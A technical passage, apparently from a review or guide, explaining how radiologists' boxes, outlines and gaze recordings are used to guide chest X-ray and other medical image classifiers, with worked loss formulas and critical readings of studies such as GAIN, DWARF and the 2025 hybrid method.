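The experts saw the attention map on top of the photograph and used a mouse to add or erase regions. These edits can change the classification, because a region with an attention value near 0 has almost no effect on the result. The map has only 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, so it can't preserve the exact edge of a lesion.

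An ordinary network classified 84.6 percent of the photographs correctly. Adding the attention map raised this to 87.5 percent, and adding a component that adjusts the weight of each feature map raised it to 87.7 percent. After the experts edited the attention maps, accuracy reached 90.3 percent. In one photograph of a suspicious lesion, the edit raised the network's probability for "suspicious" from 0.52 to 0.79.

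In this last step, the experts edited the maps of the same images that the researchers used to measure accuracy, and the network then classified those images again. Song and colleagues describe this as embedding expert knowledge in the network, although the network didn't learn from the edits. The gain of 2.6 percentage points, or about 53 photographs, depended on an expert pointing out the relevant area in every image, so it isn't evidence that the network would do better on a new patient without that help.

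The edits may also have revealed part of the diagnosis, because they followed annotations by cancer specialists that distinguished suspicious areas from benign and normal ones. Comparing them with maps edited by someone who didn't know the diagnosis would help test this. Developers can also save edited maps and retrain a network on them, which would properly test whether it learns from the corrections.

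Editing the model's map should save time when the map is nearly right, but the clinician may keep a plausible region that they would not have drawn themselves.

Rating a map is quicker still. A clinician might score it from 1 to 5 for how well it matches the region they would use. Developers can tell from a low score that something is wrong, but not whether the map missed the effusion or included too much around it, and the score gives them no region to train on. A map with a high score looks right to a clinician but may not be faithful.

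### Recording eye movements

Radiologists don't normally draw boxes, but they look at every image they report. Researchers hope to collect locations during this ordinary work with an eye tracker, a camera system that records where on the screen a person is looking. Moradizeyveh, Tabassum and colleagues (2024), in *When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning*, explain the recording's two basic units. A fixation is a period when the gaze rests on one spot, and a saccade is a rapid jump to another.

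In the REFLACX project, five radiologists dictated reports while an eye tracker measured their gaze 1,000 times a second. They then drew an ellipse around each finding as a check on the gaze data. The dataset has 3,032 readings with gaze recordings, covering 2,616 X-rays.

Recording the radiologists' eye movements still took work beyond normal reading. At the start of each session, and at least every 25 X-rays in the main phase, they had to look at 13 targets so that the system could match their eye positions to places on the screen. This calibration sometimes took more than five attempts. It was repeated every 45 to 60 minutes, which suggests that each X-ray took about two minutes or more, including the time to draw ellipses and correct the transcript. An assistant had to be in the room, and the radiologists said they tired faster than usual because they couldn't move freely. They also read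 without earlier X-rays or clinical information. Other projects have avoided some of this effort by using fewer people. At least nine of the 31 studies that Moradizeyveh and colleagues reviewed relied on a single radiologist.

To turn the recording into a heat map, software places a smooth, round spot at each fixation and adds the spots together:

H(p) = Σᵢ tᵢ exp(−|p − cᵢ|² / 2σ²)

Here p is a position in the image, cᵢ is the center of fixation i, tᵢ is its duration, and σ sets the width of the spot. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues suggest a σ of one degree of visual angle, or about 1.2 cm on their screen, to allow for measurement error. If a radiologist looks at the base of the lung for 0.6 seconds and at a distant rib for 0.2 seconds, the map is three times as bright at the base of the lung as at the rib.

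A radiologist may look at a healthy rib to rule out disease, so a gaze map records the search as well as the evidence found. In REFLACX, the average correlation between the gaze maps and the ellipses the radiologists drew around abnormalities was 0.38. An average of all the gaze maps, adjusted to the position of each patient's chest, reached 0.33. The gaze map for a particular X-ray therefore matched the ellipses only slightly better than the general pattern of where radiologists look.

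The dictation helps separate search from evidence, because radiologists tended to look at a finding shortly before they named it. For their classifier, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues made one map per finding. Each map used only the fixations in a window that began at most 1.5 seconds before the sentence naming the finding and ended at the radiologist's last mention of it in that sentence. Even these maps had an overlap of only 0.23 with the ellipses.

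### What classifiers learned from gaze

The usual way to train on gaze is to give the network an added prediction task. Besides its probabilities, the network draws a map, and training also penalises differences between this map and the radiologist's gaze map:

total loss = classification loss + λ × map loss

The number λ sets how much the map counts during training. Both outputs share many of the network's layers, so training the network to draw the map can also change the features it uses to classify. After training, the network needs only the X-ray, with no eye tracking.

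Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained a network on 1,724 X-rays with gaze data and 187,519 with labels only. They compared it with a network that had no location data and one that used the radiologists' ellipses instead of gaze. The AUC was practically the same for all three, at 0.765 with gaze, 0.767 without location data and 0.765 with ellipses. The table shows how well the networks' maps overlapped with ellipses on new X-rays.

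| Finding | No location data | Gaze | Ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten findings | 0.201 | 0.256 | 0.335 |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 0.245 | 0.335 | 0.385 |
| Lung lesion | 0.113 | 0.213 | 0.203 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.386 | 0.379 | 0.747 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.180 |

Gaze data worked about as well as ellipses for lung lesions, but it didn't help at all for an enlarged heart, probably because a radiologist can judge the heart's size without looking over its whole area. When the researchers used only 15 percent of the ellipses, the average overlap was 0.257, almost the same as with all the gaze data. They conclude that about seven X-rays with gaze data are as useful for training as one with drawn ellipses. At that rate, gaze data is worth collecting only if doing so adds very little to a radiologist's normal work.

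*Using Multi-modal Data for Improving Generalizability and Explainability of Disease Classification* (Agnihotri, Ketabi and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar result with one radiologist's recordings for 1,017 X-rays. The network distinguished normal X-rays, heart failure and pneumonia. In a five-fold test, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, the average AUC was 0.865 with gaze and 0.856 without. This difference is too small to count as an improvement, because the AUC without gaze ranged from 0.788 to 0.911 across the fifths. With gaze, the average share of the map's highlighting that fell inside boxes drawn by radiologists rose from 0.057 to 0.101. That is still low, but in one example the radiologist's own gaze map scored only 0.241.

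Watanabe, Ketabi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Disease Classification Performance and Explainability of Deep Learning Models in Radiology*, used the same recordings and reported a larger gain. Adding the gaze task alone did not improve the AUC, which was 0.872 with it and 0.873 without it. They then tried six ways of including heat maps in training, and the best reached 0.913. But the test set had only about 100 X-rays, and the 95 percent interval for the best version, 0.860 to 0.966, overlaps with that of the simpler network. That version also used Guided Backpropagation, which had failed Adebayo and colleagues' random-weights test.

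Watanabe and colleagues also found that the map drawn by the network with the added gaze task looked like the radiologist's gaze, but the network's Grad-CAM map did not. A network can evidently learn to predict where a radiologist would look while using other parts of the X-ray to classify it. This finding limits what the other two studies show, because both measured the improvement in overlap on the map that the network had learned to draw.

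## Training a model to use the regions a clinician marked

The network that Watanabe and colleagues trained on gaze learned to predict where a radiologist would look, but its Grad-CAM map did not match that prediction. Explanation-guided learning tries to correct this by penalising the classification's own heat map when it differs from the region a clinician marked. If the effusion map for our X-ray highlights the letter in the corner instead of the fluid a radiologist marked, the loss rises, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it.

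### A second term in the loss

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, write the training objective in a general form:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

This training objective has the same form as the one for training on gaze. Its second term measures how far the explanation of the network's output is from what an expert says it should be.

Suppose two networks each give our X-ray a probability of 0.80 for effusion, so each has a classification loss of 0.22. The explanation loss is 0.1 for the network that relies on the fluid and 0.9 for the one that relies on the letter. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.32 and 1.12, so training now favors the network that relies on the fluid.

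This works only if the explanation accurately reflects what the network uses to make its predictions. Otherwise, training will correct the explanation without correcting the network. The expert's knowledge also has to be right. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased explanations will produce a wrong and biased model.

### Penalising pixels that should not matter

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient as the explanation. It measures how much the network's output changes when one pixel becomes slightly brighter. For each pixel d, a person or a program sets A to 1 if the pixel should be irrelevant and to 0 otherwise. The loss for one image is

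explanation loss = Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k ln p_k)²

Here x_d is the brightness of pixel d and p_k is the probability of class k. Suppose the gradients are 0.9 and 0.4 for two pixels inside the fluid, and 0.3 and −0.2 for two pixels outside it. Only the outside pixels count, so the loss is 0.3² + (−0.2)², or 0.13.

Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients inside the fluid. When a network's prediction is already near certain, a small change in the fluid should barely affect it, and the right gradient size isn't known in advance. They also chose a penalty over deleting the irrelevant pixels because a person's marks may be imprecise.

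They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner, which served the same role as the letter on the X-ray film. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6 percent of the training images correctly but only 55 percent of the test images. Penalizing gradients in the squares raised its test accuracy to about 96 percent, matching the same network's accuracy on digits without squares.

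An expert may not have to mark every image. In a simpler test with tiny colored pictures, Ross and colleagues made the network switch from one rule to another by marking about 1,000 images, or 5 percent of the set. Fifty were enough if every training batch included marked images. They also trained a series of networks without any marks, penalizing each one for using the pixels that the earlier ones had relied on. An expert could then choose the network with the most sensible explanations. On the digits, the second network in the series avoided the squares, though a later one began to use them again in some cases.

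An input gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. If the network is very confident, the gradient at the letter can be close to zero even though removing the whole letter would change the answer. Rieger and colleagues therefore penalised the contribution of a whole region. Their method splits the network's score, layer by layer, into a part β from the region and a part γ from everything else. Apart from a rescaling step, the loss is the difference between β and a target set by the user. If a score of 2.0 consists of 1.5 from the letter and 0.5 from the rest of the X-ray, and the target for the letter is 0, the loss is 1.5.

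They applied this to a public collection of skin photographs. About half of the benign images showed a colored patch stuck to the skin, but none of the cancer images did. A program located the patches by their color, so no clinician had to mark them. The table gives results on test images without patches, averaged over three runs.

| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the images that show patches | 0.88 | 0.59 |
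| Penalty on the patch's contribution | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The penalty helped, but leaving out the images with patches gave more than half of the F1 gain. The gradient penalty may have done poorly partly because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train it on small batches with a low learning rate, and because they couldn't search widely for better settings. When they repeated the test with gray squares, the gradient penalty scored 99.0 percent, slightly better than their own method's 97.2 percent.

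The skin photographs contained a second shortcut, a ruler or similar measure, which by a rough count appeared in 13 percent of the cancer images and 5 percent of the benign ones. The network learned to use it with or without the penalty on patches. Penalising a known shortcut leaves the unknown ones in place. Penalising everything outside the lesion would also cover the ruler, but it would require someone to mark the lesions.

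Some shortcuts aren't confined to one part of the image. Rieger and colleagues gave every digit a distinct color in training and inverted the colors in the test. Accuracy was 0.2 percent for an ordinary network and no better with the gradient penalty. It reached 31 percent when they penalized the contribution of single pixels, which carry color but not shape. A difference in contrast between two hospitals' X-rays is a similar problem. It affects the fluid as much as the border, so a box around the fluid doesn't exclude it.

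### Guided attention

*Tell Me Where to Look* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced GAIN (guided attention inference network), a method that makes the Grad-CAM map part of training. The researchers were motivated by the observation that an ordinary network's map often covers only the most distinctive part of an object, because that part is enough to classify it.

GAIN adds an erasing step. The network classifies an image and computes the map, the software fades out the highlighted region, and the same network scores what remains. If the rest of the X-ray still gets a high score for effusion, the map missed some of the evidence, so the method adds that score to the loss. When an expert's outline is available, GAIN also adds the squared difference between the map and the outline:

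total loss = classification loss + score after erasing + 10 × (map − outline)²

The outline has a value of 1 inside and 0 outside. Before the factor of 10 is applied, a map value of 0.2 outside the outline adds 0.04 to the loss, and a value of 0.3 inside it adds 0.49. The network therefore has to fill the marked region as well as stay within it, which suits a precise outline better than a box.

Li and colleagues tested GAIN on a network that had learned to recognise boats partly by the water around them. The test used 50 photographs of boats without water and 50 of water without boats. An ordinary network classified 36 percent of them correctly. Erasing alone raised this to 55 percent, almost entirely by reducing false alarms on empty water. It did little for boats on land, because the erasing step makes the map include everything that helps the network recognise boats, and water still helped.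 Adding outlines of boats in nine training images raised accuracy to 66 percent, and 78 outlines raised it to 84 percent. The test is small and the researchers designed it around a known fault, so the gain is probably larger than developers should expect on ordinary data.

Researchers soon adapted the idea to medical images. In *Deep learning with attention supervision for automated motion artefact detection* (2020), Zhang, Hann and colleagues used it to check the quality of heart scans. A type of MRI called T1-mapping combines seven pictures taken during one held breath, and the result is unreliable if the patient moves. Their network estimated the probability of motion artefacts in each of six segments of the heart muscle. Without guidance, its Grad-CAM maps sometimes highlighted the stomach, the lungs or the wrong segment. The researchers computed a map for each segment and penalised the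 network for any mismatch between the map and the segment's outline.

On 2,568 scans, the AUC per segment rose from 0.885 to 0.897. The difference was larger on 163 scans that also had other defects, where agreement with the human operator rose from 83.2 to 90.6 percent. But the operator was an imperfect reference. A second person rescored the scans on which the operator and the network disagreed, and matched the network's scores in 83.0 percent of cases and the operator's in 61.2 percent. The outlines marked anatomy rather than disease, and outlines drawn by software worked about as well as those drawn by hand.

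In *Looking in the Right Place for Anomalies*, Kashyap, Karargyris and colleagues (2020) applied GAIN to chest X-rays to tell whether a cloudy area was in the right or left lung. Another network estimated the boxes from phrases in radiologists' reports, such as "left lower lung zone". The AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.77 for the right lung and to 0.78 for the left. The researchers considered the benefit limited and mostly a matter of location, and questioned how closely better maps are connected to better accuracy.

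### One map for each finding

Zhang and colleagues' six segments never overlap, but findings on a chest X-ray often occur together and may lie close to each other. Faruqui and Dubey designed their October 2026 method for such findings. It builds on their *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), which trained a separate classifier for each of seven findings. The newer method trains one network for all findings and computes a separate Grad-CAM map for each finding that is present and has at least one box.

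For the effusion on our X-ray, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The software computes a Grad-CAM map from the effusion score and rescales it so that its values run from 0 to 1.
2. It keeps only values of at least 0.5.
3. It places the effusion boxes on the map's grid and merges them into one region, ignoring boxes for other findings.
4. The penalty is the share of the kept values that falls outside this region:

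penalty = 1 − (sum of kept values inside) / (sum of all kept values)

Suppose the kept values are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the first two lie inside the effusion boxes. The penalty is 1 − 1.8/2.9, or 0.38. It would be 0 if all four were inside and 1 if none were.

Each finding needs its own map. For example, the patient might also have an enlarged heart, with the other two values, 0.6 and 0.5, inside the box around it. If the software pooled the boxes of both findings, the effusion penalty would be 0 even if the network predicted fluid partly from the size of the heart. Such a network could do well on the training data, because the two findings often occur together, but miss an effusion in a patient with a normal heart.

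The software averages the penalties within each finding, then across findings. Suppose a batch has three X-rays with an enlarged heart, each with a penalty of 0.2, and one with a collapsed lung and a penalty of 0.8. A simple average would be 0.35, but averaging by finding gives 0.5 because the rarer finding counts as much as the common one.

Unlike GAIN's squared difference, this penalty doesn't require the map to fill the box. Faruqui and Dubey chose this because boxes include healthy tissue. But the penalty is 0 even if the map has a single bright spot inside the box and misses most of the fluid, or if it has a wide, weak highlight with values below 0.5. X-rays without a finding get no penalty for that finding, so the method doesn't directly discourage a network from treating a letter on the film as a sign that the patient is healthy.

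### The test on VinDr-CXR

Faruqui and Dubey used the 15,000 VinDr-CXR images that three radiologists had each marked, and accepted any region that at least one of them had boxed. They trained on 12,000 images, validated on 1,500 and tested on the remaining 1,500. The test covered 14 findings and four network designs: the convolutional EfficientNet-B1 and the transformers ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and Swin-B. For each design they tried λ = 0 and ten values from 0.1 to 1.

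The table shows how much of each map's total highlighting fell inside the right boxes, including values below 0.5. The last two columns give F1 for all findings pooled.

| Network | Inside boxes, λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | F1, λ = 0 | F1, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
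| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

Alignment with annotations rose sharply in all four designs, and most of the increase came with the smallest weight. Classification changed much less: F1 rose in three designs and fell in one, and an average of F1 that counts every finding equally showed the same pattern. Faruqui and Dubey trained each configuration only once, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. Among the guided versions of each network, F1 varied by about 0.02 to 0.04 as λ changed, which is as large as the differences in the table. The test therefore gives good evidence that the maps moved, but little evidence about whether the classifiers improved or worsened.

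The share of X-rays on which a network got all 14 findings right is even less informative. It leveled off at 73 to 75 percent on the validation images, but 1,060 of the 1,500 test images had no findings, so a program that always reported no findings would be fully right on 71 percent of them. The guided networks reached 90 to 99 percent on the training images, which suggests they had partly memorized those images.

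Maps with more highlighting inside the boxes didn't always reach more boxes. Faruqui and Dubey counted a box as reached if at least 1 percent of its pixels had a value of 0.5 or more. Even by this lenient standard, EfficientNet-B1's maps reached slightly fewer boxes at some weights than without guidance. One would expect this from a penalty that a single well-placed spot can satisfy.

Guidance helped least with findings such as thickening of the lung's lining, where the box can be much smaller than one cell of the map. A map can then score near zero even when its bright patch is right next to the finding, so scores for large and small findings aren't comparable. In one example, part of Swin-B's highlighting for an enlarged heart fell on the blank border the software had added to make the image square.

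Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM both to train the networks and to measure the result. They say that the improvement doesn't establish faithfulness, agreement with other explanation methods or clinical validity. One reason for caution is that cells in the late layers also contain information from elsewhere in the image, so a network could in principle use information about the letter L from a cell inside the effusion box. The map would then highlight the fluid and the penalty would be 0, even though the prediction still depended on the letter. Covering the letter would reveal this. The later section on accuracy and interpretability discusses whether guided networks pass such tests.

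### The cost of second-order gradients

Grad-CAM's weights are gradients, so training the network to lower a penalty on the map requires calculating how those gradients would change if the network changed. This calculation gives a second-order gradient, which is a gradient of a gradient.

The difference is visible in a network with a single adjustable weight w, whose only feature is F = w and whose score is F². Grad-CAM's weight for the feature is the gradient of the score, 2F, so the map's only value is 2F × F, or 2w². At w = 1, this value changes at a rate of 4 with respect to w. If the program treats Grad-CAM's weight as a fixed 2, the map becomes 2w and the rate is 2, half the correct rate. In a large network, this simplification can also get the direction of the change wrong.

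The full calculation takes more time and memory, which Rieger and colleagues measured on the digits with gray squares. One pass through the training images took 4.7 seconds without a penalty and 11.2 seconds with the gradient penalty, and memory use rose by 70 percent. Their own method needs no second-order gradients, but on this task it was slower still, at 17.1 seconds, and used more memory. It needs less time and memory when developers freeze a network's early layers and train only the last ones, as they did for the skin photographs.

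Memory is the main constraint when training on large X-rays. In their study of separate classifiers, Faruqui and Dubey could process only 12 images at a time, partly because of the added Grad-CAM calculation. They trained 224 models to compare versions of the loss. For the multi-finding method, they kept the second-order gradients for EfficientNet-B1 but treated Grad-CAM's weights as constants for the three transformers. The comparison between EfficientNet-B1 and the transformers is therefore not entirely fair, and EfficientNet-B1's better alignment may partly reflect the fuller calculation.

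Another way to avoid the extra computation is to use Grad-CAM's predecessor, CAM, which takes its weights directly from the network's last layer and needs no gradients. Liao, Liao and colleagues (2022) did this in *CNN Attention Guidance for Improved Orthopedics Radiographic Fracture Classification*. All of these methods add computation only during training.

### Choosing the weight

If λ is too small, the network can ignore the clinician's marks. If it is too large, the classification loss has little effect, and the network can lower its total loss by producing tidy maps while giving poor answers. In Ross and colleagues' tests, a network trained with λ set far too high did no better than random guessing.

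Liao and colleagues measured the effect on X-rays of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone whose fractures are easy to miss. An expert drew a line along the middle of the bone, and training encouraged the network to concentrate its map there. The table shows the percentage of 100 test patients classified correctly, averaged over five training runs, for two image sizes.

| Training | 512 × 512 pixels | 768 × 768 pixels |
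|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.4 | 79.8 |
| Redesigned network, λ = 0 | 78.8 | 81.6 |
| λ = 0.01 | 80.2 | 85.0 |
| λ = 0.1 | 83.0 | 83.4 |
| λ = 1 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| λ = 5 | 80.0 | 78.8 |

Accuracy rose and then fell as the guidance weight λ increased, and at λ = 5 the guided network was no better than the ordinary one on the larger images. The best weight for the smaller images was 100 times the best weight for the larger ones, so developers can't simply copy a value from another study. Part of the gain came from a change to the network's design, which helped even at λ = 0. For ankle fractures on X-rays from a second hospital, the new design alone raised accuracy from 75.4 percent to 80.5 percent, and the best guidance raised it to 87.0 percent.

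The kind of mark made less difference than the weight given to it. A simple line gave similar accuracy to a box or a full outline of the wrist bone, but the line took 24 seconds per patient, compared with 31 for a box and 117 for an outline.

In Faruqui and Dubey's test, the largest weight, λ = 1, caused a visible problem only for ViT-B/32. Its precision fell to 0.561, so 44 percent of the findings it reported were false alarms. The weight may not be the only cause, because this was a single run.

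Developers normally choose such settings by validation accuracy, but Ross and colleagues point out that this can fail when the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images. A network that uses the letter on the film will then score well, and the λ with the highest accuracy may be 0. The researchers recommend increasing λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference to accuracy. Validation images from another hospital, if available, offer a more direct check, unless the shortcut also works there.

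## DWARF, a classifier trained on clinicians' markings

DWARF (disease-weighted network for attention map refinement) applies explanation-guided learning to an attention map instead of a Grad-CAM map. Luo and colleagues, at the universities of Bern and Zurich, presented it in 2024 to address the "human out of the loop" problem, meaning the absence of clinicians from a model's development. They expected that a classifier whose attention map matches clinicians' markings would also classify better. A year later, the same group compared the approach with a network trained on labels alone and found that the markings made little difference to classification.

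### One head for each finding

DWARF starts from DeViDe, an image-text model trained to connect chest X-rays with disease names. Given an X-ray and the word "effusion", it uses cross-attention to produce a probability for effusion and an attention map. According to workshop slides by Luo and colleagues, a short description ("excess fluid around the lungs") worked no better than the name.

The researchers found it hard to train this attention map directly on a radiologist's outline because the outline has values of 0 and 1, while the attention values had no fixed range. For each finding, they added a small network, called a head, that converts the attention map to the outline's scale. On seven findings, the heads raised the Dice overlap from 0.23 to 0.36 and the AUC from 0.866 to 0.873.

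The heads' starting weights also mattered. With random starting weights, a head tended to highlight the same area on every X-ray. This can score fairly well for effusion, because the fluid usually collects at the base of the lung, but the map then doesn't depend on the image. Luo and colleagues instead start each head as an identity matrix, a grid of weights with 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, so the head at first outputs the attention map unchanged. Training then refines a map that already contains what the pretrained model learned. The researchers illustrate the benefit with example images but give no scores for it.

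The heads also make the overlap figures harder to interpret. The penalty applies to a head's output, so the head can lower it by changing the map, for example by brightening the base of the lung, while the model's underlying attention stays on the letter in the corner. Identity initialisation gives the head a better starting point but doesn't prevent this problem, which Watanabe and colleagues had already found in their gaze-trained network. Luo and colleagues didn't cover the highlighted regions to see whether the predictions changed, so they have evidence that DWARF's maps align with annotations but not that the maps are faithful.

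DWARF trains on one finding at a time. In each pass through the training images (epoch), it uses a single finding, such as "effusion", as the text, cycling through the findings in order. Over 500 epochs, each of 13 findings gets about 38 epochs. With only four findings, each would get 125. Doubling the epochs to 1,000 raised the Dice overlap for 13 findings from 0.181 to 0.230, but the AUC only from 0.816 to 0.823.

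### A Dice score with extra weight on false positives

To compare a head's map with the outline, DWARF uses a version of Dice overlap that counts highlighting outside the outline more heavily. Let TP be the number of highlighted cells inside the outline, FP the number of highlighted cells outside it, and FN the number of cells inside it that the map misses. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is

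weighted Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FN + w × FP)

Suppose a radiologist's outline of the effusion covers 4 cells, the map covers 6, and they share 3. Then TP is 3, FN is 1 and FP is 3. With w = 1, the score is the ordinary Dice overlap, 6/10 or 0.60. With w = 2, it falls to 6/13, or 0.46. A map that covered only the three shared cells would score 6/7, or 0.86, with either weight.

The extra weight compensates for a network's tendency to highlight too much. This tendency arises because DWARF compares maps with outlines only on X-rays where the finding is present, so the network gets no penalty for highlighting a healthy lung.

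Luo and colleagues print this score itself as the loss. Training minimises the loss, so their formula as printed would favour maps that miss the effusion, since a map with no overlap has the lowest score. Their maps moved toward the outlines, so the program presumably minimised one minus the score, which is 0.54 in the example with w = 2. *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that uses DWARF's design, does print the loss as one minus the score, but its formula adds up only the pixels inside the expert's region. False positives can't occur there, so the extra weight on them would have no effect.

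Luo and colleagues report neither the value of w for DWARF nor the weight of the map loss relative to the classification loss. This makes the result hard to reproduce, because the best weight can vary with details such as image size. The 2025 follow-up sets w to 2 and gives both losses equal weight.

### Results against GAIN

Luo and colleagues compared DWARF with a network they call GAIN, after the guided-attention method of Li and colleagues. They used three chest X-ray datasets: ChestX-Det, VinDr-CXR and CheXlocalize, the Stanford benchmark with radiologists' outlines. All figures in the table are percentages, so an AUC of 81.94 means 0.8194.

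| Dataset | Network | AUC | F1 | MCC | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-Det | GAIN | 80.90 | 48.57 | 42.65 | 13.90 |
| ChestX-Det | DWARF | 81.94 | 53.73 | 49.87 | 18.24 |
| CheXlocalize | GAIN | 83.64 | 62.86 | 50.18 | 11.91 |
| CheXlocalize | DWARF | 84.93 | 63.44 | 50.79 | 13.40 |
| VinDr-CXR | GAIN | 78.51 | 45.20 | 36.48 | 7.23 |
| VinDr-CXR | DWARF | 80.01 | 47.05 | 39.55 | 10.21 |

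DWARF scored higher on every measure, with a gain in AUC of 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points. Its Dice overlap with the annotations was still low, at 18.24 percent. If the outline and the map each covered 400 pixels, they would share only about 73.

Most of the improvement over DeViDe, the pretrained model, didn't depend on anything specific to DWARF. DeViDe had an AUC of 74.24 on ChestX-Det before any further training. DWARF scored 7.7 points higher, and GAIN accounts for 6.7 of those points.

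The overlap was much better for some findings than for others. The researchers grouped the 13 findings in ChestX-Det partly by how well a U-Net, a network trained to draw outlines, could locate them. The U-Net's Dice overlap was 83 percent for an enlarged heart, 35 percent for an effusion and 4 percent for a nodule. On the group of four common findings (collapsed lung tissue, enlarged heart, consolidation and effusion), DWARF reached a Dice overlap of 41.47 percent, compared with 14.38 percent for GAIN. DWARF's advantage shrank when the harder findings were included, though each finding also got fewer training epochs in that case.

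Luo and colleagues also tried replacing the radiologists' outlines with ones drawn by the U-Nets. On seven findings, DWARF's best Dice overlap was 36.94 percent using the U-Nets' outlines and 39.11 percent using the radiologists'. The replacement might reduce how much radiologists have to draw, but a U-Net also needs outlines to learn from.

### Where the feedback came from

DWARF trains on boxes and outlines that radiologists had already drawn for the public datasets. It reuses the same marks in every training cycle, whatever mistakes the model is making by then, and no clinician reviewed the maps between cycles. Luo and colleagues describe DWARF as a way to use expert feedback and bring clinicians into the training loop, but it is a form of explanation-guided learning rather than an expert feedback loop, in which a clinician would see the effusion map and correct it.

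After training, two clinicians compared pairs of maps for 20 cases. One preferred DWARF's map in 18 cases and the other in 15, or 82.5 percent overall. The test measured only which map they liked better, although the slides present the result as increased confidence in the model. It also covered only the four common findings, for which DWARF's maps are best. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. They also report that specificity, here meaning not highlighting healthy areas, mattered more to the clinicians than overlap, which is a reason to penalise false positives.

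### A missing baseline and conflicting figures

The most direct way to measure what the marks contribute is to train the same network with and without them. Luo and colleagues list a network trained further on labels alone among their baselines, but no row in their results clearly matches that description. They say they trained the GAIN network with a classification loss and a Dice loss, apparently without the original method's erasing step. If so, GAIN also used the radiologists' marks, yet its Dice overlap on ChestX-Det was 13.90 percent, almost the same as the 13.89 percent for KAD, a pretrained model that had not trained on them. Elsewhere they label a row "GaIN(cls)", which suggests labels only, and the figures in that row are given for seven findings but appear in another table for four. The comparison between DWARF and GAIN could therefore be between two ways of using the marks or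 between using them and not using them.

It is also unclear whether the results on CheXlocalize and VinDr-CXR come from an external test. Luo and colleagues mention further training only on ChestX-Det, which would make the other two datasets external, but they say they have not yet tested how well DWARF transfers.

Several figures conflict. The table shows DWARF's Dice overlap on ChestX-Det, in percent, as it appears in three places.

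| Number of findings | Text of the paper | Tables of the paper | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| 7 | 34.9 and 35.6 | 39.1 | 35.6 and 39.1 |
| 13 | 18.1 | 18.2 | 18.1 and 18.2 |

Every version is higher than GAIN's, so these differences don't cast doubt on the direction of the change in the maps. The classification results are less certain. DWARF's F1 on ChestX-Det is 5.2 points higher than GAIN's in the paper, but 0.2 points higher on the slides (59.13 against 58.97). The improvement in AUC on CheXlocalize is 1.3 points in the paper and 0.4 on the slides. On the slides, GAIN's MCC on ChestX-Det is higher than DWARF's (62.65 against 49.87), though 62.65 may be a typing error for 42.65.

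The researchers also call some results "max" values without saying what they took the maximum over. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so they may have taken the highest value reached during training. In that case the best AUC and the best Dice overlap could come from different versions of the network, and both would be too high if the researchers picked them using the test images.

### The 2025 re-test and the hybrid method

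Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*. They used the four common findings in ChestX-Det, with 3,025 X-rays for training and validation and 553 for testing. They trained each version five times, with a different random training-validation split each time, and kept the network with the best validation AUC.

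Their own method, H-EGL (hybrid explanation-guided learning), adds a loss that needs no clinician. It encourages the network to use different regions for different findings by penalising similarity between their attention maps. For two maps A and B, the similarity is

similarity = Σᵢ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σᵢ Aᵢ² × √Σᵢ Bᵢ²)

Suppose the effusion map has values of 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0 in four cells, and the map for an enlarged heart has 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0. Only the second cell is bright in both, so the top of the fraction is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Both square roots are 1, so the similarity is 0.36. It would be 1 for two identical maps and 0 for two with no bright cells in common. Four findings make six pairs of maps, and the added loss is the average similarity over those pairs. The full objective is

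total loss = classification loss + α × annotation loss + β × similarity loss

The annotation loss is one minus DWARF's weighted Dice score, with a setting equivalent to w = 2. The hybrid weights this loss by α and the similarity loss by β, with both set to 1. Setting β to 0 removes the similarity loss, and Shu and colleagues treat the resulting version as DWARF. Setting α to 0 instead removes the loss based on clinicians' marks. With both at 0, the network is the KAD baseline, trained on labels alone. The table gives averages in percent, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

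| Training | AUC | MCC | Drop in AUC from validation to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAD baseline | 88.1 ± 0.3 | 57.5 ± 2.3 | 2.5 |
| GAIN | 88.0 ± 0.4 | 57.2 ± 2.0 | 2.7 |
| DWARF | 88.4 ± 0.2 | 56.3 ± 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Similarity loss only | 89.3 ± 1.0 | 56.5 ± 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Hybrid | 89.3 ± 0.7 | 58.3 ± 2.5 | 1.5 |

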